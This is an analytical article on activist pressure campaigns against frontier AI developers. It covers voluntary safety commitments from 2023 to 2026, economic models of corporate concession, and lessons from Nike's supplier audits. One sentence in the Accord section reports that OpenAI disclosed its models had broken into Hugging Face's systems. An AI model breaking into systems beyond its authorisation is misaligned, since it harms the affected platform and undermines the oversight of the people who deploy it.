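# Corporate pressure campaigns over AI developers' safety commitments

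## What a corporate pressure campaign is, and what AI developers have promised

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a named company meet a stated demand by making it harder to refuse. Students and labour groups ran such campaigns against clothing brands over sweatshops in the 1990s, and animal-welfare groups later used the method to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Since 2023 a small number of advocates, including some who worked on the egg campaigns, have used it on frontier AI developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The advocates want these companies to adopt safety policies and stick to them.

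Scholars classify such campaigns as private politics, which means trying to change company conduct by direct pressure instead of through law. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) credits the concept to work Baron published in 2001 and 2003, and treats the corporate campaign as the means of carrying it out.

### The four parts of a campaign

Baron and Diermeier (2007) modelled an activist group's campaign against a company as a demand, a promised reward if the company complies, and a threat of harm if it does not. In practice, campaigners also have to choose a target, and they rarely inflict all the harm at once. A working definition of a pressure campaign therefore has four parts: a named target, a specific demand, harm that increases for as long as the target refuses, and a stated way for the target to end the campaign.

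A company under pressure weighs the cost of resisting (what it expects to lose if it refuses and the campaign goes on) against the cost of conceding (what it expects to lose by doing what the campaigners ask). Suppose, with invented figures, that resisting would cost a company $10 million and conceding would cost $4 million. It should concede, but only if that would end the campaign and avoid the $10 million loss. If it expects the same campaigners to return next month, conceding would leave it $14 million down instead of $10 million.

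A campaign can harm its target through the target's customers, investors, employees or the public authorities it deals with, and the route it uses is its leverage. Most of the harm is to reputation, which is why campaigners work so hard for press coverage. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how activists facing companies that were hard to hurt this way went after their supply and distribution chains instead. In such cases, the target is the company that receives the demand. If advocates ask a bank to stop buying a developer's chatbot, the bank is the target, though they hope to influence the developer.

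### What falls outside the definition

Lobbyists try to change the law, which the company then obeys. In a lawsuit, a judge decides what the defendant owes, so doing what the plaintiff wants may not end the case. Mass protests often don't target a company, or they make a demand that no company could meet alone, such as a worldwide halt to AI development. Private engagement has a target and usually a request, but no threat. Animal Charity Evaluators (2014), which assesses animal-welfare groups, used "corporate outreach" for both friendly relationship-building and public pressure, but only the second is a pressure campaign. Ratings compare companies and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

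Campaigners use all of these as tactics. A group may file a lawsuit or stage a protest during a campaign, and the effort is still a campaign if the target knows what it could do to end the pressure.

One borderline case is the public list of companies' safety policies kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A late-2025 copy of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named the companies that had promised such a policy and not published one. Being named might well embarrass a company, but METR makes no demands or threats on that page and writes that it hopes to enable "dialogue, comparison, and critique". The list is at most a rating, though a campaigner could quickly base a demand on it.

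The other case is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The demand was fairly precise, but the letter was an appeal, because it had no single target and the signatories had no means of their own to penalize laboratories that refused. If the laboratories did not pause, the letter called on governments to step in. A letter can still imply a threat. If a group with a record of escalating writes to one company, the company's lawyers will read the letter with that record in mind.

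### How a campaign runs

Campaigners start with research. They look for a company that can do what they want, a demand that outsiders could check has been met, and a way to make refusal hurt the company. With AI developers, this means a lot of reading, mostly of the company's own policies and past promises.

Campaigners then ask in private. In EA Global's *Corporate reform for animals* (2018), a speaker from The Humane League, an animal-welfare charity, explained that the group started with discussions and launched campaigns only if those produced no commitment. By then, it and its allies had pledges from over 300 US companies. Animal Charity Evaluators recorded the same order in the League's university campaigns. Organisers first met the dining service on each campus, and about one in twenty switched immediately. At the other campuses, the organisers went on to collect student signatures.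 Even when a meeting doesn't bring a switch, it takes very little effort and tells the dining service what the group wants.

A deadline turns the request into a threat, because the company now knows when talks will end. If it hasn't agreed by then, the campaigners go public with their demand and usually an account of the refusal. They then escalate from petitions and social media to advertisements, protests at offices, and approaches to investors or large customers. The order matters because the company responds to what it expects next as much as to what has already happened, so a group that uses its strongest tactic on the first day has little left to threaten.

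If the pressure works, the target makes a concession, meaning that it publicly agrees to all or part of the demand. Often it promises to act years later. *Tactics In Practice*, Faunalytics' guide to research on animal-welfare campaigns, reports that most cage-free egg pledges were made in 2015 or later, and that 2025 was the most common deadline. This can leave ten years between a company's announcement and the date when anyone can say it has broken its pledge. Campaigners therefore need to distinguish a concession from compliance, which is the target's actual conduct measured against what it agreed to. Monitoring compliance is the last stage of a campaign. If the company falls short, campaigners can start again and cite its own promise.

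AI campaigns often begin there. Developers had made a good many promises before anyone campaigned against them.

### The groups

Few of the organisations that press AI developers do only that.

- The Midas Project, a small US non-profit whose founder, Tyler Johnston, came from farm-animal campaigns, tracks developers' safety promises and campaigns over broken ones. It is the closest of the five to the cage-free model.
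- PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and lobbies for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models.
- Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.
- The Future of Life Institute, besides its open letters, grades developers on safety.
- Encode, which young activists founded as Encode Justice, works mainly on legislation and has opposed parts of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

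### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, public promises on safety that no law required at the time. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists a second group that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

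The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
2. work toward sharing information on risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
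5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on every significant new model;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Campaigners use the sixth commitment most because anyone can check whether a report exists. The report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks, and adversarial testing results. Developers now usually call this report a system card or model card. The commitment sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its card some weeks after releasing the model can claim to have complied.

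It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they list GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model since then. If it means the time of each model's release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything else on the market, so a developer in second place has no obligations under them. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Such laws have begun to appear, so a developer could argue that the commitments have expired.

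An Associated Press reporter noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that breaks a public promise could face the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute. The agency decides whether to use that power, and campaigners cannot invoke it themselves.

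### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments obtained the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

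These companies promised to produce safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the February 2025 AI summit in France. In its framework, each company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This promise is far stronger than anything in the 2023 text, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate".

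The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains two more loopholes. Companies may change their approach over time if they explain the change publicly, and they may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would itself increase risk. The signatories also reaffirmed nearly all of the 2023 commitments as current best practice, so xAI, Elon Musk's company, took on the promise of public reporting through Seoul even though it never joined the 2023 commitments. The text provides for no penalties or inspector, but each company agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking it.

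### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. By December 2025 there were twelve, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them.

Most developers' safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer picks a few kinds of catastrophe, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. It describes the level of capability that would make each danger serious and tests its models against that level. When a model reaches it, the developer has to tighten security and add safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating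 a known threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

All twelve frameworks include safeguards on deployment. METR found that nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. In only seven does the developer say it intends to test in a way that draws out a model's full abilities. A campaigner who wants to hold a company to a pause should therefore first check that its framework includes conditions for one.

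A framework is a standing policy, while a system card describes what the developer tested on one model, what it found, and which safeguards it applied. An outsider can compare the two to look for missing tests, but the developer writes both and can revise the framework whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* traces Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

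### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing.

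Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four commitments at length. Each company will:

1. monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not break into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
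4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The third is new as a firm promise, because the Seoul text mentioned outside evaluators only "as appropriate". But there is no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them, so campaigners can ask whether a company has hired an auditor but may never learn what the auditor found.

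The Accord is not legally enforceable. Common Dreams (2026) reported that when Trump was asked whether it was binding at all, he replied, "I think it's morally binding." The signatories did say that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Governments brokered all three joint agreements, and the last followed a summer in which OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is therefore hard to count any of the agreements as a concession to campaigners. Some may be attempts to keep campaigners away. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes firms that began to regulate themselves to lessen social pressure and avoid becoming targets. Campaigners can only hold a company to promises it made, and the agreements have different signatories.

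| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Own framework by December 2025 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | July 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | joined February 2025 | yes | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | July 2023 | yes | yes | no |
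| Microsoft | July 2023 | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | no | no |

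## When a company gives in to a campaign

Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, wrote that a company gives in to a campaign when it expects holding out to cost at least as much money as giving in. He was replying to *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, August 2023), which urged AI safety advocates to copy the methods of animal advocacy groups. Johnston had run corporate campaigns at one such group, The Humane League, before he turned to AI.

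Johnston called this an oversimplification, since companies are full of people who sometimes just want to do the right thing. He still thought it explained most of the difference between the companies that gave in and those that didn't. This was his impression from his own campaigns, and he warned that he had no statistics to support it.

### Johnston's rule

A company deciding whether to give in has to forecast the consequences of both resisting and conceding. For resisting, Johnston listed bad publicity, unhappy employees, strained relations with business partners and possible new regulation, all of which affect future revenue. The cost of conceding looks easier to estimate, because a food company can start buying cage-free eggs within weeks or months and pays a low double-digit percentage premium on one ingredient. But Johnston wrote in his notes that the company also gets some reputational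 benefit from conceding, since cage-free eggs are good marketing, and that it has to consider whether activists will now see it as an easy target.

In symbols, a company concedes if

R ≥ C − G + E

where R is the expected cost of resisting, C is the direct cost of doing what the campaigners ask, G is the reputational gain, and E is the expected cost of further demands from activists who now think the company is soft. A large E is one reason a company might fight a demand that would cost it almost nothing to meet.

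If G is large enough, the company will agree without any threat. Harris recalled that The Humane League's British branch won about fifty commitments in its first year with one employee, mostly by making requests nobody had made before, though he hadn't verified the figure. Those companies may have thought the change was good for business, and they may also have known what the League did to American companies that refused.

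The rule's weakness is that it fits either story, since anyone who sees a company concede can decide afterwards that R must have been big enough. The rule is useful only if someone can estimate the costs before the company decides. This is feasible for eggs because the price premium is easy to look up. Johnston was less sure about AI developers, whose cost of conceding may have no upper limit.

### Promises that a company can break

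Johnston's rule covers only whether a company makes a promise. The following extension, which is not his, covers whether the company keeps it. Suppose outsiders notice a broken promise with probability d, and exposure costs the company P in bad press, a renewed campaign and perhaps lawsuits. The company then expects to lose d × P by breaking its promise. If that is less than the cost of compliance, a company that cares only about money will make the promise and then break it.

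In an invented example, switching to cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain an extra $5 million. The chain expects a campaign to cost it $8 million, the good publicity from a pledge to be worth $1 million, and later demands to cost $2 million. Campaigners rarely check on old pledges, so d, the chance that a broken pledge is exposed, is 0.2. Exposure would cost the chain $10 million.

| What the chain does | Expected cost |
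|---|---|
| Refuses | $8 million |
| Promises and complies | 5 − 1 + 2 = $6 million |
| Promises and defaults | (0.2 × 10) − 1 + 2 = $3 million |

The chain does best by promising and then defaulting. If campaigners check more often and d rises to 0.6, the expected penalty for defaulting becomes $6 million, which is more than the eggs cost, so the chain keeps its promise.

If the campaign is weaker and threatens only $4 million of harm, a chain that has to keep its promise will refuse, because conceding would cost it $6 million, but a chain that expects to get away with breaking the promise will make it, because that costs only $3 million. Poor monitoring therefore brings campaigners more pledges, and the extra ones come from companies that don't intend to keep them. A group that starts checking seriously should expect to win fewer pledges.

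The wording of a promise also affects d, because it's very hard to catch a company breaking a vague one. Johnston observed that food companies will happily promise to "strive" for animals' welfare but are much more reluctant to promise to meet a named certifier's guidelines.

How easily outsiders can check whether a company is keeping its agreement depends on the business. Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* describes how the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a US environmental group, policed the agreements it won. After the retailer Home Depot agreed to phase out wood from old-growth forests, RAN's volunteers learned to recognise such lumber and walked the aisles looking for it. Nobody can inspect a bank's loans that way, so Citigroup agreed to give RAN confidential data every quarter. RAN also wanted agreements that a court could enforce, but no company would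 accept one. RAN's main penalty for a broken agreement was to restart the campaign.

A company can also default without planning to. Ford pledged to raise the fuel economy of its SUVs by 25 percent by 2005, then announced that it would miss the goal because demand for large SUVs had surged. Here d was 1 because Ford disclosed the default itself. Presumably keeping the promise had become more expensive than breaking it, but the failed pledge contributed to RAN's decision to campaign against the company.

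### Baron and Diermeier's model

Economists had a formal version of the concession rule long before Johnston wrote his. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company that earns π₀ with its current practices, and would earn π₁ with the practices the activist wants, concedes if

π₁ + r ≥ π₀ − h

where r is the promised reward and h is the threatened harm. This is nearly the same comparison as Johnston's. The harm has to be at least as large as the lost profit minus the reward, which might be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the company alone.

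In the model, the activists don't know whether a given company will respond to pressure. With probability p, the company weighs costs as above; otherwise it refuses on principle, whatever the threat. If it refuses, the activists have to carry out the threat at their own expense, or the next company won't believe them.

Activists in the model raise their demand until conceding is only just worthwhile for the company. A company that gives in therefore ends up poorer by h, the harm the activists threatened, than if nobody had campaigned against it. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion. Activists also threaten more harm against companies that are more likely to respond. In the paper's worked example, the threatened harm is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the company's chance of responding, so it is four times as large at 80 percent as at 50 percent. Activists can make bigger threats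 against these companies because they will rarely have to carry them out.

This gives companies a reason to look stubborn. A company that would prefer to give in may fight shareholder resolutions and sue regulators to build a reputation for toughness, which is the opposite of what the activists wanted. Johnston's worry about easy targets is reasonable, since more radical groups targeted Starbucks after it accommodated moderate ones.

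RAN chose Ford over General Motors as the target of its climate campaign, even though GM had opposed climate measures more strongly. Its reasons follow the model fairly closely. Ford had one prominent brand in the United States while GM spread its cars over nine, so bad publicity would hurt Ford more (a low cost of inflicting harm). Ford's chairman had supported environmental causes, so RAN thought the company more likely to respond (a high p). Other groups were already campaigning against Ford, which added to the pressure. Ford also had the worst fuel economy of the American carmakers, but in the worked example this doesn't affect how much activists gain from a campaign.

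How easily activists can hurt a company depends heavily on its customers. PETA, an animal-rights group, won its campaigns over animal testing against cosmetics firms but lost those against pharmaceutical companies, because people can switch cosmetics much more easily than medicines. RAN had a similar difficulty with Boise Cascade, a timber company with little public profile, so it targeted the shops that bought the wood. The copy-shop chain Kinko's agreed quickly, and Home Depot followed. RAN prepared advertisements aimed at customers of Lowe's, another home-improvement chain, and Lowe's gave in before any of them ran, solely because of what it expected to happen. Boise Cascade then faced the loss of part of its market and agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests.

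Activists mostly rely on threats because praise is hard to turn into money. RAN didn't believe its endorsement would raise a company's sales. It also doubted it could prove to a company that a boycott had reduced its sales, so it avoided the word "boycott" and attacked companies' reputations.

In the simplest version of the model, a company that refuses takes the punishment. Baron and Diermeier then let the company fight back, and set the campaign's chance of success at θh/(θh + f), where f is the effort the company puts into fighting and θ is the public's sympathy for the cause. The company fights if it expects the activists to use a victory to extract as much as they can. If the activists can commit to their original demand, a responsive company gives in at once, although they have to run a less aggressive campaign to get this result. A group with a record of leaving companies alone after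 they concede should therefore win faster.

RAN also campaigned against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects. Citigroup held out for three years and JPMorgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately. The model can produce all of these outcomes with suitable values of p and the cost of fighting, but nobody could have measured those values beforehand. The model is more useful for working out whether a change in costs makes a company more or less likely to concede than for predicting what a particular company will do.

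A second group can make conceding easier. Harris describes how animal welfare groups divide the work between "good cops" that work closely with industry, such as Compassion in World Farming, and "bad cops" that apply pressure, such as The Humane League. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) discusses a similar arrangement around the retailer Staples, where pressure from RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner. A company that settles with the friendlier group may also avoid appearing to give in to threats, which would keep E down.

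All this assumes that activists can do real damage, though they have very little money. RAN expected a campaign to take three to five years and cost $1 million a year, out of an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million. Spending on that scale could hardly hurt Citigroup by itself, so the damage has to come from what other people do when they hear about the campaign, and most of them hear about it from the press.

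### What the studies found

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), management professor Brayden King tested which companies concede to boycotts, using boycotts that major national newspapers in the United States had reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms in his sample, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

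King explains this by arguing that executives worry more about their reputation than about lost sales. He gave the Institute for Policy Research at Northwestern University the example of PETA activists boycotting KFC, which would barely affect revenue because the activists presumably bought little fried chicken beforehand. If King is right, R in Johnston's rule consists mostly of damage to reputation, and campaigners can impose it without persuading any customers to leave.

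The 37 percent figure includes both cheap and expensive concessions. In 2001, for instance, Toyota cancelled an advertising campaign after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow PUSH Coalition threatened a boycott. Cancelling an advertisement is far cheaper than rebuilding a supply chain. The figure also covers only what companies agreed to do, and some may not have followed through.

Share prices are one way to measure the harm. King and Sarah Soule (2007) studied protests against US corporations that *The New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990. They looked at abnormal returns, the difference between the actual and expected returns on a company's shares. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the shares fell by 0.4 to 1.0 percent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and that the falls were larger when the stories were longer. For a company worth $10 billion, this would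 be a loss of $40 million to $100 million, many times what RAN spent on a campaign.

King and Soule found that bigger protests had no more effect than smaller ones, and boycotts no more than other kinds of protest, according to BYU, the university where King then taught. They had expected both to do more damage. Protests about labour or consumer issues had a larger effect. Companies that had already received heavy press coverage were less vulnerable, probably because investors had other information to go on. This is a bad sign for campaigns against the leading AI developers, which are in the news every day.

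A fall in the share price is a paper loss for shareholders, and it may not last. King and Soule measured how investors reacted, so their results can't show whether the companies later changed anything.

King (2011) studied 133 boycotts of 177 firms. The Kellogg School of Management reports that share prices fell an average of 0.5 percent after the announcement, and about 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. Boycotts of companies with strong reputations got about 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies with no reputation, according to Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*.

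Together with the 2008 results, this gives campaigners conflicting reasons for choosing a target. An admired company attracts reporters, but a company whose reputation is slipping is more likely to give in. The best target might be a famous company that has just had a scandal. A scandal can also break during a campaign. RAN had been campaigning against the banks for two years when Enron, WorldCom and other scandals involving several of the banks became public. Alan Murray of *The Wall Street Journal* thought the scandals had left the banks without the courage or the credibility to stand up to RAN. If he was right, it's hard to tell how much the banks' concessions were due to the campaign and how much to the scandals.

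Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, built a dataset of over 600 cases that was not limited to boycotts. "Secondary stakeholders" are groups, such as activists, that have no contract with the company or formal role in it. Eesley and Lenox argue that a request gets attention because of its power, legitimacy and urgency, which depend on the combination of the group, the request and the firm. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders*, which appears to summarise this study, reports that companies responded better to groups with more money, to groups that had targeted several companies, and to requests on issues the public seemed to consider legitimate.

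The last finding is in some tension with the common practice of targeting one company at a time. Baron and Diermeier explain that practice by noting that customers can easily switch from a single target to its rivals, which makes the threat stronger. But a company has less reason to fear that agreeing will put it behind its rivals if they face the same demand. Both effects could be real, in which case a single target loses more by resisting, while companies targeted as a group lose less by conceding.

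### Which campaigns the studies miss

Richer groups may win more often because companies fear them, or because the groups have the staff to work out which companies are about to give in anyway. Concession rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and most of the findings above have the same problem. Baron and Diermeier warned that if activists choose their targets strategically, studies of campaign success have to account for selection bias.

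Suppose that 30 of the 100 companies in an industry would give in to a campaign. Activists with good judgement pick 20 companies, and 15 of those give in. Their success rate is 75 percent, but only 15 of the other 80 companies, or about 19 percent, would have given in. A campaigner who relied on the 75 percent figure when targeting one of those 80 would greatly overestimate the chance of success.

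The choice of demand also distorts the results. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists demand the most from the companies most likely to respond. A researcher who compared such campaigns might find that large demands succeed as often as small ones, and wrongly advise other activists to ask for more.

King drew his boycotts from five newspapers, so his data omit any that those papers didn't mention. Most of those probably failed, which would make 37 percent too high as an estimate for boycotts in general. Other omissions bias the estimate downward. Groups like The Humane League talk to companies first, and a company that agrees in private never faces a boycott. Some companies also change their practices early to avoid a campaign. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, they can avoid one by making less than half the change the activists would have demanded, as long as the activists honor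 the bargain. It isn't clear whether King's estimate is affected more by the many weak campaigns missing from his data or by the many willing companies.

Press attention may cause fewer concessions than King's results suggest. Reporters write more about serious misconduct, and executives have more reason to give in when the misconduct is serious. Coverage and concessions would then go together even if the coverage had no effect on executives. The share-price studies partly avoid this problem because the falls came so close to the protests. But protests often follow bad news about a company, and that news could have lowered the price by itself.

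Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, addressed part of the problem by studying both how environmental activists chose companies and how the companies responded, using US campaigns from 1988 to 2003. This approach lets researchers compare the targets with companies the activists left alone, but it can't fully correct for things that activists know and researchers don't, such as whether a chairman is sympathetic. Campaigners could provide a better test by listing the companies they were willing to target and choosing the order at random. But a group that can run only three campaigns at a time won't want to use one on a company it expects to refuse.

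The selection problem is more serious for AI campaigns than for most others. Animal groups could choose among hundreds of food companies and leave the stubborn ones for later. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a campaigner worried about one model has to deal with whichever company built it. So even if these success rates are accurate for the companies activists chose, they are probably too high for AI developers.

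## Codes of conduct without compliance: the anti-sweatshop campaigns

It's usually hard to find out what companies do after they give in to a campaign. Researchers have been able to check in the clothing industry because brands inspected their suppliers' factories for years, and Nike gave its records to outsiders. Many brands had conceded to anti-sweatshop campaigners by adopting a code of conduct, a list of rules on pay, hours, age and safety that suppliers must follow. Compliance with the code depends on what happens in factories that the brand usually doesn't own.

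### How Nike came to adopt a code

Nike designs and markets its products and pays other companies to make them. Locke, Qin and Brause (2006), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, counted more than 800 supplier factories with over 600,000 workers, while Nike employed about 24,000 people. As costs rose in Japan, and then in Korea and Taiwan, Nike encouraged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. Critics began objecting to wages and conditions in the factories in the 1980s. Nike's managers at first replied that the workers weren't Nike employees, so the company had no responsibility for them.

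In 1992 Nike wrote a code of conduct that every supplier had to sign and post in the factory. Criticism still grew over the following years, as the press reported underpaid workers in Indonesia, child labour in Cambodia and Pakistan, and bad conditions in China and Vietnam. In May 1998 Nike's co-founder Phil Knight admitted that "the Nike product has become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse." Nike then raised the minimum age for workers to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere, and required its shoe suppliers to meet American standards for indoor air. It also built a compliance staff of 90 people in 21 countries. Other companies were writing codes too, and by 2003 a World Bank study estimated that there were over 1,000.

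### What Nike's own audits found

Nike's most thorough inspection was the M-Audit, launched in 2002. Its compliance staff spent 48 hours in a factory over several days and checked more than 80 items. A score of 100 meant full compliance with the code. Locke and colleagues had scores for 575 factories, which averaged 65 on the first audit and ranged from about 20 to 90. The average was 77 in the Americas and 58 in South Asia.

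Nike audited 117 of these factories a second time, and their average score improved from 64 to 70. But Nike also gave each supplier a grade from A to D, based on all its audits and visits, and these grades fell more often than they rose. Among 763 factories with more than one grade, 36 percent ended with a lower grade than they started with, 22 percent ended with a higher one and 42 percent ended with the same one.

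The M-Audit relied heavily on documents, while the grades reflected the judgement of Nike's local staff. Compliance managers suggested to the researchers that suppliers had learned to prepare their paperwork, and perhaps to coach their workers, without fooling the local staff. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Nike had also become more demanding over the years, so some factories' grades may have fallen even though conditions there hadn't worsened. And the study has no comparison group of factories without a code, so it can't rule out that conditions would have deteriorated further if Nike had done nothing.

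Locke went on to study other brands in *The Promise and Limits of Private Power*, which draws on internal audit reports, access to more than 120 factories and 700 interviews in 14 countries. He found that improvements seemed to have levelled off. Factories had made basic progress in areas such as health and safety, but much less on excessive hours or workers' freedom to form unions. Many also cycled in and out of compliance, so a factory could pass one audit and fail the next.

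### Why the audits changed so little

Nike announced its M-Audits beforehand, which gave managers time to prepare. Suppliers that worked for several brands told Locke and colleagues that they moved their fire extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming, because each brand's code specified a different position. Auditors can see where a fire extinguisher is, but to check past working hours they have to rely on time records, which managers can falsify, and interviews, for which managers can coach workers.

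Auditors also have reasons to overlook problems. Brands and suppliers pay the private firms that inspect factories, and those firms want to be hired again (external audits of AI developers would have the same problem). In the 1990s, an Ernst & Young audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam caused a scandal over this kind of conflict. After several scandals involving outside auditors, Nike decided to do the in-depth audits itself. This made them more consistent, but it meant that Nike was checking its own suppliers against its own code.

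Purchasing practices were perhaps the deepest problem. Fashions change quickly, so clothing brands often give factories short contracts and small or unpredictable orders. A factory with a rush order can meet the deadline by making people work overtime, which the code restricts. If it refuses the order, it may lose the customer. The brand's purchasing department then pays for work done in the overtime that its compliance department is trying to limit. Locke argues that both departments have to change how they work, and that brands, suppliers and consumers have to divide the costs and rewards differently.

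Nike's records give some support for this. Factories that Nike's staff visited more often had higher M-Audit scores, even when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff. Some of the other visitors were production specialists who helped suppliers reorganise their work. The factories they helped could schedule orders better and avoid excessive overtime, and their managers didn't want to lose workers they had spent money training. This is only a correlation, though, and Nike may have preferred to send its specialists to factories that were already well run.

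Scores were also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law. Similarly, *Production Goes Global* found that factories in China complied markedly less than those in countries with stronger regulators and civil society. Codes therefore seem to work worst where workers have the least other protection. Swagath (2026), in *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says*, described wage audits still failing to protect workers from underpayment.

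### Wages in Indonesia

The best evidence that the campaigns helped workers comes from Indonesia, where activists targeted the suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas. In *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions and industries before and after the campaigns began. Such a comparison is meant to separate the effect of activism from whatever else was raising wages. In an invented example, if pay grew by 60 percent at targeted plants and 40 percent at similar plants elsewhere, the extra 20 points could be attributed to the campaigns, provided that nothing else had favoured the targeted plants.

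Harrison and Scorse found that the campaigns led to large increases in real wages. Targeted firms also invested less and made lower profits, and smaller plants became more likely to close. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), estimated that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose 50 percent, but this was the combined effect of the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage.

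Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, found that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment in textiles, footwear and clothing, although the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment in manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. Some plants closed, but the surviving ones hired enough people to make up for the closures. Growing demand for their products made this easier, and the result might not hold in a shrinking industry. Economists often warn that forcing up wages will put workers out of work, and the finding led Tim Harford, a *Financial Times* columnist, to publicly reconsider his views on such campaigns, as Middlebury's *MIIS Professor’s Article Convinces Financial Times Columnist to Rethink Economics of Sweatshops* recounts.

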